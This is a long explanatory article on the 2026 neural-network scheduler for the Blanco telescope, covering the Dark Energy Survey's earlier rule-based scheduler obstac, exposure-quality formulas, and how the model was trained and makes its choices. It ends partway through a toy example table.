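# The AI system that scheduled the Blanco telescope in 2026

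## What was announced in 2026, and what does a telescope scheduler decide?

A telescope scheduler is the program or person that decides which patch of sky a telescope photographs next, and through which filter. In 2026 a research group based mostly in Illinois used a neural network for this job on the Víctor M. Blanco Telescope in Chile, which has a 4-metre main mirror. A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and this one was trained on old observing records. It chose its targets one photograph at a time as the Moon moved and the air changed.

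Northwestern University announced the work on 31 July 2026 in a press release, *First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing*. The release claimed that an AI system had, for the first time, planned observations on a national facility and adapted the plan as conditions changed. The system had completed two observing runs during the northern spring and summer. Alex Drlica-Wagner, one of the project's two leaders, said it performed about as well as a human and that the next step was to teach it to do better. The University of Chicago published a second version of the release under the same title on 5 August.

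On 2 August, Darth Sahara (2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ впервые самостоятельно спланировал работу телескопа*, that AI had planned a telescope's work by itself for the first time. The headline no longer specified that this was a large national telescope, though the text did. Universe Today's *The Telescope That Points Itself* (2026), published on 10 August, was more measured and noted that the team had only wanted the first deployment to match an experienced astronomer.

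The technical paper, *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control*, appeared in November. In it, Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues (2026) claim the first real-time deployment of a learned autonomous scheduler on a leading national observatory. They limit the claim to learned schedulers because programs with hand-written rules were already scheduling telescopes. The paper also clarifies that the network copied schedules from obstac, the rule-based program that ran the Dark Energy Survey (DES), a large mapping project on the same telescope, rather than studying human astronomers at work. Northwestern University put the training data at 13 years of observations, but Hur and colleagues give six years.

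### The people, the institute and the instrument

Drlica-Wagner is an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago and Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory near Chicago. He led the project with Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, a computer scientist at Northwestern. Three others did the work at the telescope: Rachel Hur, a doctoral student in Chicago and the paper's first author; Paul Chichura, a postdoctoral researcher; and Guillermo Damke of NOIRLab, the US national centre for ground-based astronomy, which runs the observatory. Eric Neilsen of Fermilab, another of the paper's authors, had earlier been lead author of the written account of obstac, so the group that trained the network had firsthand knowledge of the older program.

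They worked through the NSF-Simons AI Institute for the Sky (SkAI), which the US National Science Foundation and the private Simons Foundation fund with a $20 million grant. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern to lead $20 million National AI Research Institute in Astronomy*, the astrophysicist Vicky Kalogera directs the institute, which brings together 83 people from 25 partner organisations. The partners include Fermilab and the University of Chicago, which is a core partner. SkAI's founders promised to make its tools open source, and Hur and colleagues have put their training code online.

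The Blanco telescope stands at 2,200 metres on Cerro Tololo, a mountain in Chile. It carries the Dark Energy Camera (DECam), a 570-megapixel instrument that Fermilab built with money from the US Department of Energy. A single exposure, meaning one photograph through one filter, covers about 3 square degrees, roughly fifteen times the area of the full Moon. Astronomers use the telescope to map large parts of the sky because this view is very large for a telescope of its size.

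### Why the time is scarce, and who decides how to spend it

Astronomers sometimes wait months for time on a major telescope. They may get a few hours, which they lose if clouds come over. "You cannot re-run the lost night," Hur said in the University of Chicago's release.

The Dark Energy Survey (DES) aimed to photograph 5,000 square degrees, about an eighth of the whole sky, to study why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. *Dark Energy Survey's Observation Strategy, Tactics, and Exposure Scheduler* (Neilsen, Annis and colleagues, 2019) reports that an agreement with the national observatory gave the survey 525 nights over five years. That averaged 105 nights a year, and all other projects had to share the telescope's remaining nights. The agreement also required an even mixture of moonlit and moonless time, so DES could not take only the darkest nights. The weather in the third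 year was worse than any in the historical record, and the survey needed a sixth season of 52 nights to finish.

Observing time is also lost within each night. Most DES exposures lasted 90 seconds, with at least 27 seconds between the end of one and the start of the next. At that pace, the camera takes about 30 exposures an hour and spends almost a quarter of the night not collecting light, even without clouds or long telescope moves.

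Several quite different decisions lie behind each of those exposures, and "AI planned a telescope's work" could describe any of them.

Awarding telescope nights to DES began with a proposal, *The Dark Energy Survey*, in which Frieman (2013) set out the scientific case to the national observatory. Every year, the survey and the observatory then exchanged draft calendars so that other projects could fit around DES.

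The project must also decide what to photograph. In a fixed number of nights, mapping a wider area means mapping it less deeply, and Dark Energy Survey (DES) scientists ran simulations before choosing 5,000 square degrees. They divided that area into fields, fixed patches of sky about the size of the camera's view. The DES paper *Survey Operations* describes a plan to observe each part of the area ten times in each filter. With roughly 1,600 fields and five filters, the plan required about 80,000 exposures.

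Every couple of minutes throughout the night, a telescope scheduler chooses the next exposure from those left on the list. The choice depends on where the telescope is pointing, where the Moon is, how steady the air is and what the survey still needs.

The machinery then carries out the choice. The mount swings the telescope to the field, the dome turns with it, the filter slides into place, the shutter opens, and the electronics read out the picture.

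The neural network took over the choice of the next exposure. People had won the observing time and drawn up the list of fields, and the network picked from that list. It sent its picks to the telescope's existing control system, which pointed the telescope and took the images. A national observatory restricts which programs can control a 4-metre telescope, and Drlica-Wagner described the infrastructure connecting the network to the control system as one of the project's main achievements.

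### What makes one exposure better than another

Each possible next exposure combines a field with a filter, which lets through one band of colour and blocks the rest. DES used five filters, g, r, i, z and Y, ranging from blue-green light through red to the near infrared. The survey needed all five because astronomers estimate a galaxy's distance from its colours, so a field with no g exposures was unfinished no matter how good its z exposures were.

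Astronomers call the move from one pointing to the next a slew. The longest slews on the Blanco telescope, of around 100 degrees, take about four minutes, which is enough time for two 90-second exposures with their gaps. A schedule full of long slews yields fewer images, though slewing doesn't affect the images themselves.

The field's position in the sky matters more, because it determines the airmass, which is the amount of air the light crosses relative to looking straight up. Airmass is 1 overhead, about 1.4 at 44 degrees from overhead, and 2 at 60 degrees. More air absorbs more of the light and blurs the image. It also makes the sky background brighter, because the upper atmosphere glows faintly and a slanting line of sight passes through more of the glowing layer. DES did not allow exposures for its wide map beyond an airmass of 1.4.

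Airmass changes all night because the Earth turns. Astronomers track this with the hour angle, which measures how far a field is from the meridian, the north–south line through the point overhead. The hour angle is negative when the field is in the east and rising, zero when it is at its highest, and positive when it is in the west and sinking. Neilsen and colleagues give a formula for height above the horizon that can be used to work out how long each field stays usable. A field that passes directly over Cerro Tololo stays below airmass 1.4 for nearly three and a half hours on either side of the meridian. A field on the celestial equator, near the northern edge of the DES map, stays below it for only about 2.3 hours on either side.

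The scheduler can only respond to the remaining conditions. Seeing is the blurring of star images by turbulence in the atmosphere. Astronomers measure it as the width of a star's image at half its peak brightness (full width at half maximum, or FWHM), in arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree). Poor seeing spreads a faint galaxy's light over more of the sky background, which makes the galaxy harder to detect, and blurs close neighbours together. It also degrades measurements of galaxy shapes, which DES needed to trace how gravity bends light. *The Dark Energy Survey: Data Release 1* reports median image widths from 0.84 arcseconds in the z band to 1.12 in the g band.

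Sky brightness is the light that reaches the camera from the sky itself. The Moon is the main source, and it affects some filters much more than others. Air scatters blue light strongly, which is why the daytime sky is blue, so a bright Moon lights up the entire sky in g and r. In z and Y, it mostly brightens the area around it. Neilsen and colleagues call observing in g and r generally futile with the Moon up. A scheduler therefore saves moonless hours for the bluer filters and uses the redder ones in moonlight, away from the Moon. DES kept every field at least 30 degrees from it.

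Cloud attenuation is the share of light that clouds remove. Thin cloud may leave a usable image that shows fewer faint objects, while thick cloud makes the image unusable.

### Putting a number on an exposure

Comparing exposures by hand would now be awkward. Is a sharp image in moonlight better than a blurred one in the dark? DES answered with a single number, the effective exposure time scale factor, written t_eff:

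t_eff = η² × (0.9″ / FWHM)² × (b_dark / b)

Here η (eta) is the fraction of light that gets through the atmosphere, FWHM is the width of the star images in arcseconds, b is the measured brightness of the sky, and b_dark is a reference brightness for a dark sky overhead. Each filter has its own b_dark because even a moonless sky glows more in the infrared. In nominal good conditions, with a clear, dark sky and images 0.9 arcseconds wide, every factor is 1 and so is t_eff. If the images narrow to 0.75 arcseconds under the same sky, t_eff rises to 1.44.

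The formula looks arbitrary, squares and all, but it follows from how faint objects show up against the sky. Neilsen, Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting magnitude, t, teff, and image quality in DES Year 1*, derive it from the signal-to-noise ratio, which says how clearly an object stands out from random fluctuations in the background. The signal from a star grows in proportion to η and to the exposure time t. The noise comes mostly from the sky. It grows with the square root of b × t, and also with the FWHM, since a wider image takes in more background. Divide one by the other:

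signal / noise ∝ η × t / (FWHM × √(b × t)) = √(η² × t / (FWHM² × b))

The terms for observing conditions all multiply t under the square root, so bad conditions have the same effect as a shorter exposure. This is also why terms such as η are squared. If cloud halves the light from a star, η² falls to a quarter, and it takes four times the exposure to make up the loss.

On a clear night with 1.2-arcsecond seeing and a sky 0.5 magnitudes brighter than dark, η² is 1 and the seeing factor is (0.9 / 1.2)², or 0.5625. Magnitudes are a logarithmic scale of brightness on which 5 magnitudes are a factor of 100, so half a magnitude is a factor of about 1.58 and the sky factor is 1 / 1.58, or 0.63. Multiplying the three factors gives a t_eff of about 0.355, which means that a 90-second exposure is worth about 32 seconds in nominal conditions. If thin cloud lets through only 80 percent of the light,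 η² falls to 0.64 and the same exposure is worth about 20 seconds.

Pointing lower in the sky also reduces t_eff. For a moonless, cloudless sky and seeing that would produce 0.9-arcsecond images overhead, an approximation from Neilsen and colleagues gives a t_eff of 1 overhead, about 0.69 at airmass 1.2, and about 0.50 at airmass 1.4, the DES limit. A field at that limit therefore needs about twice the exposure time of one overhead.

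There is good evidence that t_eff measures what it should. In a 2016 note, Neilsen and colleagues compared it with the faintest stars that DES's first-year exposures picked up. The two moved together as the formula predicts, and the middle half of the exposures fell within a band 0.07 to 0.14 magnitudes wide, depending on the filter. The measure is also convenient because its values can be added for exposures of equal length, so two exposures at 0.5 are worth one at 1. Hur and colleagues note that a 10 percent gain in t_eff is roughly a 10 percent gain in the efficiency of the whole operation. In a 525-night survey, that would be about 52 nights, the length of the extra season DES needed.

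The t_eff formula doesn't account for whether the survey needed an exposure. DES needed similar depth across its whole area in all five filters, but a telescope could score well by photographing one field repeatedly as it passed overhead, which would map almost none of that area.

### Why the best exposure now can be the wrong one

Each field a scheduler chooses changes the choices that come after it. A scheduler that calculates t_eff for every field on the list and takes the highest would be easy to write, but it would not account for this effect.

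Suppose two fields are left. One is directly overhead and worth 1.0. The other is low in the west, close to the airmass limit, and worth 0.5. If the telescope observes the overhead field first, the western field may sink past the limit before its turn. In the opposite order, the telescope gets 0.5 from the western field, and an hour later the overhead field is still worth about 0.95. Missing the western field hardly matters if it will be back in good position tomorrow, but at the end of the season it can mean waiting a year to observe it.

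Choosing a filter poses the same kind of problem. On a moonless night, a z exposure may well have a higher t_eff than a g exposure of the same field. But g, unlike z, can't be observed in moonlight, so a survey that uses its dark hours on z won't be able to finish g.

Hur and colleagues compare telescope scheduling to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. The number of possible routes grows rapidly as cities are added, and no known method solves every large case both exactly and quickly. Telescope scheduling is harder in some respects because targets move across the sky and drop below the horizon, the value of observing one depends on that night's atmospheric conditions, and an urgent request from another project can interrupt the schedule partway through.

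Neilsen and colleagues describe how a sensible rule, always photographing whatever is crossing the meridian, would have damaged DES even without bad luck. The survey observed from August to February. Stars rise about four minutes earlier each night, so over those months the western fields leave the night sky first and the eastern fields leave last. Under the meridian rule, the telescope would have made good progress on the eastern fields in October and November, when they were high in the second half of the night. By the end of the season, little besides the eastern fields would have been in view, and much of the work on them would already have been done. The fields in the middle of the map would still have been missing exposures but would have been out of reach. To avoid this, obstac had to point west of the meridian for part of the time, at fields already past their highest point, which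 made the images somewhat shallower.

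## How was the Blanco telescope scheduled before?

When the Dark Energy Survey (DES) began in 2013, a program called obstac, short for Observing Tactician, was already choosing most of its exposures. DES took an image about every two minutes, and human observers could not practically keep up with the bookkeeping, according to *Survey Strategy*, a DES web page for general readers. The observers set up the observing system, turned on obstac and let it choose.

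An early version of the Dark Energy Survey (DES) scheduler was tested between November 2010 and January 2011, during a preparatory campaign called PreCam. *PreCam, a Precursor Observational Campaign for Calibration of the Dark Energy Survey* (2012) reports that this prototype picked targets for the vast majority of the science observations. The team ran it in advance on a simulation of the coming night and recorded the exposures it selected for each time, so the plan could not adjust by itself if conditions changed after dark. The DES version chose each exposure shortly before the camera took it, using recent measurements of the air. The Blanco telescope therefore already had a scheduler that adapted during the night before 2026.

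### A decision every two minutes

Neilsen and colleagues describe obstac's job as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated choices. The model has an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent that matters to them. At any moment the environment is in some state. The agent reads the state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance. Then the agent chooses again. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how things got there. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, which can be written as a function:

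a = π(s)

where s is the state, a is the action and π is the policy.

For DES, the agent was obstac. The state included the time, the telescope's pointing, the position of the Moon, the expected seeing and the record of finished exposures. It had to include that record because what a survey should do next depends heavily on what it has already done. An action was either one exposure for the wide map or a fixed sequence of exposures for the survey's supernova search. After a wide-map exposure, about two minutes had passed, the telescope was pointing somewhere else, one fewer exposure remained, and the air might have become steadier or more turbulent.

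Some of the state was a forecast. To predict the seeing, obstac combined two recent values:

Y(now) = 0.8 × Y(one step ago) + 0.14 × Y(two steps ago)

Y is a measure of the seeing, rescaled so that zero is typical for the month, and the steps are five minutes apart. The two weights add up to 0.94. After ten minutes of steadily bad seeing, the program therefore predicted only a slight return towards normal over the next few minutes. A separate model predicted the sky's brightness from the atmosphere's natural glow and scattered moonlight.

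obstac had no live data on clouds, so it could not steer the telescope away from a cloudy patch of sky towards a clear one.

obstac also calculated no reward, which most textbook versions of the model include. A reward is a number that scores each step, and a program can learn by trying to collect more of it. obstac did not react to its own successes or failures. Instead, the survey scientist ran simulations, scored them with separate programs and changed the rules by hand.

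### What obstac ruled out

Before ranking exposures, obstac removed those that were finished or already in the queue, along with wide-map exposures of fields above airmass 1.4. It also excluded fields within 30 degrees of the Moon, where the background light can vary so much across an image that the image is hard to process even when the sky is not too bright overall. It rejected a wide-map exposure if it expected the sky to be more than 1 magnitude brighter than a fully dark sky, or about 2.5 times as bright. For supernova exposures, the limits were looser, at 3 magnitudes in g and r and 2 magnitudes in the redder filters.

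Once the telescope had photographed a field through one filter, obstac also excluded overlapping fields in that filter for the rest of the night. DES had chosen ten short visits over a few long ones so that it would see each galaxy under a variety of conditions, and two visits on the same night would have defeated that purpose.

Much of the list was also unavailable until later years. DES planned its wide map as ten tilings, each a complete layer of fields covering the whole area. In the first season, obstac scheduled fields from four tilings over part of the map, and in the second, from the same four over the rest. Two more tilings became available in each later season. DES wanted to finish each season with a fairly even map instead of ten half-finished layers.

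Finally, people could block an exposure by hand, usually because a star was so bright that its scattered light would always spoil the image.

Poor seeing alone did not rule out a wide-map exposure. DES simply repeated any exposure whose star images turned out wider than 1.6 arcseconds.

### Supernovae or the wide map?

DES consisted of two surveys. One made the wide map, and the other repeatedly observed ten fields to find type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that astronomers use to measure distances. These supernovae brighten and fade over a couple of months, so the survey needed to observe each field about once a week. Eight of the fields had one sequence of exposures each. The other two, which DES observed more deeply, had a separate sequence for each of four filters. That made 16 sequences, which lasted from 14 minutes to more than an hour.

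obstac began by checking whether any of these sequences had gone more than seven days without a visit. If conditions allowed it to observe one, it took the most overdue. DES scientists called this the "supernova dead-man". If every available sequence was four days old or newer, obstac turned to the wide map.

Between those two ages, the program chose based on the seeing. If it predicted images wider than 1.1 arcseconds in the i band overhead, it chose the oldest supernova sequence, and otherwise it chose the wide map. Blurring makes a supernova's brightness harder to measure, but it can ruin the measurement of a galaxy's shape, so it made sense to observe supernovae when the seeing was worse.

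This worked well when bad nights were isolated. But after a long cloudy spell, all 16 sequences were overdue at once, and the next usable night went entirely to supernovae instead of the wide map. In the third season, which had the worst weather on record, supernova sequences took 35 percent of the useful observing time, up from 30 percent in each of the first two seasons.

The rule also didn't account for breaks in observing. DES typically had five nights off each month around full Moon, so a sequence last observed three days before the break would be overdue after it. People dealt with this by entering the dates on which obstac should run every supernova sequence, however recently it had been observed.

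### Nine steps to one exposure

If the choice fell on the wide map, obstac still had to pick a field and a filter. The details changed many times over the six seasons, but Neilsen and colleagues give a typical version with nine steps:

1. Keep only fields within an airmass limit that becomes stricter as the seeing gets worse.
2. Keep exposures with a predicted t_eff, or useful depth relative to nominal conditions, above a minimum. In good seeing this was 0.5 for g, r, i and z, and 0.3 for Y.
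3. In moonless time, keep the filters that suit the conditions, usually g, r and i.
4. Keep the fields in the highest-priority part of the map.
5. Divide the fields into one-hour bands, either by how close they are to the meridian or by how soon they will sink to airmass 1.4, and keep the most urgent band.
6. If any fields are within 4 degrees of the telescope's current pointing, keep only those.
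7. Keep the fields in the lowest-numbered tiling.
8. If any fields are within 35 degrees, keep only those.
9. Take the northernmost field left if the telescope is pointing at the northern part of the map, and the southernmost otherwise.

The order of the steps matters a lot because obstac did not add up points for sharpness, urgency and distance, so a field eliminated at one step could not make up for it at a later one. Suppose two fields are left, one 3 degrees away that will reach the airmass limit in two hours, and one 20 degrees away that will reach it in half an hour. When obstac sorts by how soon fields will reach the limit, it discards the nearby field before it compares distances, so the telescope makes the longer move.

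When seeing was very poor, with an expected image width above about 1.4 arcseconds, obstac took only g and Y exposures, because DES did not use those filters to measure galaxy shapes. In moonlight, the limits on sky brightness and t_eff ruled out g, r and often i without a list of preferred filters.

Sometimes no exposure passed, and obstac turned to what Neilsen and colleagues call the "desperate tactician". It looked for fields in tilings meant for future years, and then for any supernova sequence, even one observed recently. If that failed too, and the Sun wasn't coming up, it chose a field near the point overhead, whether or not DES already had the image or needed that part of the sky.

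### How the airmass limit followed the seeing

According to the standard theory of turbulence, the width of a star's image grows with airmass X as

FWHM ∝ X^(3/5)

Suppose that obstac will accept images up to 1.1 arcseconds wide and predicts a width of 1.0 arcsecond overhead. At airmass X the width will be 1.0 × X^(3/5). Setting this equal to 1.1 and solving for X gives the limit:

X = (FWHM limit / predicted FWHM)^(5/3) = (1.1 / 1.0)^(5/3) ≈ 1.17

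Fields within about 31 degrees of overhead are acceptable, and lower ones would be too blurred. If the predicted blur drops to 0.9 arcseconds, the formula gives a limit of about 1.40, which is also the survey's fixed limit. In bad air the formula can give a limit near or below 1, which would leave almost no sky to observe, so obstac never set the limit below 1.1, or about 25 degrees from overhead.

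The main text of Neilsen and colleagues' account gives the exponent in the seeing law as 5/3 instead of 3/5. Their appendix and their formula for the airmass limit use the correct value. With the misprinted exponent, an image at airmass 1.17 would be about 1.3 arcseconds wide, well above the 1.1 that the program was trying to stay under. Neilsen and colleagues also checked the correct law against pairs of DES exposures taken within ten minutes of each other. The image widths roughly followed it, with a lot of scatter that they attributed mostly to quick changes in the air.

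### Why short slews were nearly free

The telescope can move while the camera reads out each exposure. A move of less than about 4 degrees usually fits within the 27-second gap between exposures, so going to a neighbouring field adds no time apart from an occasional few seconds.

However, a program that always chose the nearest field would let the telescope drift west until it reached the edge of the allowed region. During an exposure of about two minutes, the Earth's rotation carries the field about half a degree west, and the telescope follows it. To cancel this drift, obstac slightly favoured steps of half a degree to the east. Its exposures formed trails from west to east on a map of the stars, while the telescope kept pointing in roughly the same direction relative to the ground.

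### Why it worked in the west

Obstac chose the one-hour band by sidereal time, which is measured by the stars instead of the Sun and shows which strip of sky is crossing the meridian. At early sidereal times, when the western part of the DES map was overhead, it chose fields close to the meridian, where they were highest. After a certain sidereal time, which people could adjust, it switched to the fields that would be the first to sink to airmass 1.4 in the west. This kept it from finishing the eastern fields too early and having nothing left to observe at the end of the season.

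Always working in the west could cause the same problem at the start of the season, when only the western fields are up in the early evening. If the telescope also photographed them later in the night and the weather stayed good, it would finish them too soon and have nothing left to photograph in the early evening. The first season ran late relative to the fields' positions in the sky, and obstac always worked in the west. After that it used both methods.

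The one-hour bands were also a compromise. Always taking the most urgent field would have made the telescope swing back and forth between north and south. Within a band, the program usually had several fields to choose from and could keep its slews short.

When a long slew was unavoidable, obstac went to the northern or southern edge of the map and worked inwards. As a result, when poor weather left the first four tilings unfinished in the second season, the missing exposures were concentrated in the middle of the map. These were the easiest to fill in later, because fields in the middle stay at a good airmass for longer than those at the northern edge.

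### What people did

On most nights, observers were told to switch on obstac and let it run until morning. An "enable auto" button on the camera's control screen started the program, which then added exposures to a queue and topped it up whenever the camera started the next one. Observers could still add or remove exposures at any time. Neilsen and colleagues conclude that scheduling required little expertise or effort from observers, and report that obstac never failed during operations.

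Most of the human work came before each season, when the survey scientist put the latest strategy into obstac and ran it through simulated seasons with different tactics and calendars. The simulations used the same decision-making code as the actual observing. For clouds, they replayed estimates that observers on Cerro Tololo had recorded since 1975 of how many eighths of the sky were covered in each quarter of the night. The 38 years of records were enough to simulate seven separate five-year surveys, but they included nothing as bad as the survey's actual third season.

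The results helped the survey's leaders decide which nights to request from the observatory, and also informed decisions about the rules. When simulations before the fourth season showed that DES could not finish on time even with perfect weather, a task force compared several remedies. It found that another half-season would help a great deal and a full one would add little more, and the survey requested and eventually received 52 extra nights.

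After each night, the data team measured the new images and marked the bad ones so that obstac could repeat them. An automatic process then simulated the following night several times with different seeing. At 4 p.m. Chilean time before most nights, the observers met the operations scientist and the survey scientist to go over these simulations, the weather forecast and any decisions that might come up. They sometimes skipped the meeting when nothing had changed.

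The Moon caused some of the hardest scheduling problems. Several supernova fields lie near its path across the sky, so it was too close to them on two or three nights a month, in addition to the five nights around full Moon that DES gave up. These two gaps overlapped in October and November, but in September and December they could fall one after the other, which made a weekly visit difficult even in good weather. Near the full Moons of those months, people sometimes had to adjust the schedule by hand, and even then some gaps between visits were long.

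In the sixth season, DES dropped the supernova search and used some of the poorer nights for calibration and other small projects. Observers ran these from prepared lists of exposures, some of which astronomers had written by hand. Near the end of the survey, people also changed the priorities of some fields so that obstac would finish specific areas on specific nights.

Neilsen and colleagues regret building so many assumptions about DES into the scheduler, because this made it harder to change later and limited its use for other surveys. After DES ended, they separated the scheduler from the camera's control system. Whenever the queue changed, the control system wrote its contents to a file and signalled that it was ready for more. An outside program could read that file and write another with new exposures, which the control system then loaded. This let any project using the camera supply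 its own scheduler, and observers could still turn it on and off from the same screen.

### Who was the expert?

The model's training data came from schedules made by a program called obstac. Hur and colleagues mean this program when they write about how closely the model matches "the expert". In Northwestern University's announcement of the 2026 system, Drlica-Wagner said the team compared the model's predictions "to what astronomers actually did", which gives the wrong idea of the training data.

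The press release's wording is understandable, since the records reflect plenty of human judgment. Astronomers wrote obstac's rules, spent years adjusting them and occasionally overrode the result. Drlica-Wagner knew this history well, having co-written the 2019 account of the program. But on a normal night, the astronomers pressed a button and did not weigh up the Moon and the seeing before each of those tens of thousands of exposures.

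Northwestern said that the new model had learned on its own, and contrasted it with a system programmed with rules that astronomers had developed over decades. Nobody wrote those rules into the model, but it learned from schedules produced by obstac, a program that followed such rules. A good imitation would therefore reproduce much of obstac's behaviour without anyone having to program it again. That could be useful, but it is a smaller achievement than working out how to schedule a telescope from the sky alone.

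Drlica-Wagner also called the system's performance comparable to a human's. The technical paper compares the model with obstac's schedules and with two very simple rules, but not with an astronomer choosing fields by hand. Its results therefore can't show how either the model or obstac compares with a skilled person.

Obstac was also not perfectly consistent. Its rules changed between seasons, and some of its choices were close to arbitrary. On a moonless night, for example, the filter step kept g, r and i together, so the choice among them could depend on which field was nearby or which tiling was unfinished. Hur and colleagues observe that the program often chose g and r interchangeably in similar conditions, and did the same with z and Y. A model can learn from such records that dark time is for the bluer filters, but it often can't reliably predict which one obstac picked.

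## How does the trained model choose the next exposure?

The model that ran on the Blanco telescope in 2026 is a small neural network that scores every possible next exposure, and the program around it picks the one with the highest score. The network learned this scoring from records of what obstac had done, but it contains none of obstac's nine steps.

The trained model only schedules a telescope. Its input is a list of numbers about the sky, the telescope and the survey, and its output is another list of numbers. It is not a language model like the ones behind chatbots, and it can't follow a written instruction or explain a choice.

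### Six seasons of examples

Hur and colleagues took their examples from the records of the Dark Energy Survey's wide map, which span 758 nights over six observing seasons. The observatory gave the survey only 577 nights, and the difference is probably because many of the 758 were half-nights. The University of Chicago's press release mentions 13 years, which perhaps run from the start of the survey in 2013 to the announcement in 2026.

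On 69 of the nights, DES observed only its supernova fields, which obstac chose by separate rules. Hur and colleagues removed these nights and kept the other 689. The model therefore learned how obstac built the wide map, but not how obstac decided between the map and the supernova fields.

Each example pairs a situation with the exposure that obstac chose in it. The 80,219 examples average about 116 per night, or nearly four hours of observing at one exposure every two minutes. Hur and colleagues divided the nights at random into three groups. They trained the network on 553 nights (63,824 examples), used another 68 (8,417 examples) to decide when to stop training, and kept the remaining 68 (7,978 examples) to test the finished model.

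Hur and colleagues divided the data by night because examples from the same night are so alike. Two minutes after one exposure, the Moon has hardly moved, the seeing is usually similar, and obstac has often gone to a neighbouring field. The telescope's pointing in one example is also the answer to the example before it. If they had shuffled all 80,219 examples together, almost every test example would have closely resembled some of the training data, and a network could have scored well by memorizing those examples. Holding back whole nights tests the network on nights that were not in its training data.

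This is still a fairly easy test. The test nights come from the same six seasons as the training nights, so a test night in November 2016 may well have training nights on either side of it, with the Moon in nearly the same phase and the survey at nearly the same stage. Good results on such nights show that the model can fill gaps in the DES records, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle a different survey.

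### What goes into the network

The network receives some numbers that describe the whole situation and others that describe each patch of sky it might choose.

| Input | Describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope's pointing and current filter | Whole situation | Telescope |
| Positions of the Sun and Moon | Whole situation | Calculated from the time |
| Sky brightness in each filter | Whole situation | Predicted by a physical model |
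| Seeing | Whole situation | Predicted from exposures in the last 15 minutes |
| Survey progress in each filter | Whole situation | Record of finished exposures |
| Airmass | Each patch | Calculated |
| Slew distance from the current pointing | Each patch | Calculated |
| Distances from the Sun and Moon | Each patch | Calculated |
| Time until the patch sets | Each patch | Calculated |
| Share of the local survey already finished | Each patch | Record of finished exposures |

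Some of these inputs overlap but are more useful together. For example, a patch in the east and a patch in the west can have the same airmass, but the western one will set much sooner, so the network can use the time until setting to determine which can wait.

Seeing is the only item in the table that depends on a measurement of the air, and about seven exposures are available to measure it in fifteen minutes. The Sun, the Moon, the predicted sky brightness and the airmass all follow from the time and the telescope's position, and the survey's progress follows from the exposures already taken. If the seeing stayed constant and every exposure ran on time, someone could run the network in the afternoon and get the whole night's schedule. Northwestern University announced that the system adapted its plan as environmental conditions changed, and seeing was the only one of those conditions that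 the system could not have calculated in advance.

The inputs include no measurement of clouds. Darth Sahara reported that the algorithm corrected its plan for changes in cloud cover, but the list of inputs that Hur and colleagues give does not support this. If cloud moves over the western half of the sky at midnight while the east stays clear and the seeing doesn't change, the network receives the same inputs as on a clear night. It therefore gives the western patches the same scores and may well point the telescope at the cloud.

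Adding a cloud camera would not fix this by itself. obstac had no live cloud data either, so a network trained to copy its records would have no examples of avoiding clouds to learn from. Hur and colleagues account for clouds only afterwards, when they estimate how good the chosen exposures were. Even then, they assume that cloud covers the whole sky evenly, because the telescope's camera had measured it only where the telescope was pointing.

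The network's inputs also omit some things that influenced obstac, such as the tiling numbers and the priorities that people had set by hand for particular fields. The share of the local survey already finished partly indicates which tiling obstac was working on, but the network can still receive identical inputs in two situations where the missing information could have led obstac to choose differently.

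Hur and colleagues also note that the inputs for a patch include no information about the fields around it, so the network can't distinguish the last hole in an otherwise finished region from one unfinished patch among many. A scheduler needs this information to cover the sky evenly without leaving isolated gaps. They suggest adding it with a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points, or with larger patches that summarise the smaller ones inside them.

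### 30,400 possible choices

The network chooses a patch of sky, which the program then turns into a field. The patches come from HEALPix, a standard way of dividing a sphere into pieces of equal area. *The HEALPix Primer* presents it as a tool for analysing maps of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe.

At the resolution that Hur and colleagues use, HEALPix cuts the whole sphere into 12 × 32² = 12,288 patches of about 3.4 square degrees each, slightly more than DECam photographs in one exposure. A ring of 128 patches lies along the horizon itself. Half of the remaining 12,160 are above it, which leaves 6,080 patches to choose from. Each can go with any of the five filters:

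6,080 × 5 = 30,400 possible actions

Astronomers usually give positions in coordinates fixed to the stars. Hur and colleagues instead fixed the patches to the ground, defining each by its compass direction and height above the horizon. A patch 60 degrees up in the south-east always has an airmass of about 1.15, whatever stars are in it. DES photographed only an eighth of the sky, so the network would have had no examples from the other seven-eighths if the patches had been fixed to the stars. Instead, it can apply what it learned, such as which heights are good to observe at, to stars that DES never photographed.

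It doesn't carry over to every part of the local sky, though. DES kept its wide map below airmass 1.4, which covers only about 29 percent of the sky above the horizon. In the records, obstac scheduled almost no exposures in the other 71 percent. The network can learn from this that low patches are bad choices, but hardly anything about which low patch to choose if a different survey needed one.

The fields move relative to the ground as the Earth turns. A field near the celestial equator crosses a patch in about seven minutes, so a patch may contain one field now, two a little later and then none.

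### One decision, step by step

Before each exposure, the network condenses the inputs that describe the whole situation into 128 numbers. Training, rather than a person, determines what each number represents, based on what helps the network match obstac's choices.

The network then joins the 128 numbers to the inputs for one patch and passes the combined list through three layers. Each layer does the same kind of calculation:

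output = f(W × input + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and f is a simple function called LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Without f, the three layers would amount to one weighted sum, and a given increase in airmass would always lower a patch's score by the same amount, whatever the other inputs were. But obstac tightened its airmass limit as the seeing got worse, and a network needs something like LeakyReLU to imitate this. Each layer also rescales its numbers to a common range, which keeps the training steady.

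The network computes a score for the patch with each filter and repeats the calculation with the same weights for every other patch.

Reusing the weights makes it possible to learn from so few records. With 63,824 training examples and 30,400 actions, there are only about two examples per action, so a network that learned about each patch separately would have very little data on each one. Because the weights are shared, an example from one part of the sky adjusts the scores of similar patches everywhere else. Sharing weights also keeps the network small. A layer that turns 128 numbers into 128 others has 16,384 weights, so the three shared layers have roughly 50,000 in total, compared with billions in a large language model.

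Here is a toy case, with four candidates and invented scores. It is a moonless hour, and the telescope has just finished an exposure.

| Candidate | Slew | Airmass | Invented score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A in g | 2° | 1.10 | 2.0 | 46% |
| Patch A in r | 2° | 1.10 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Patch B in r | 25° | 1.35 | 1.0 | 17% |
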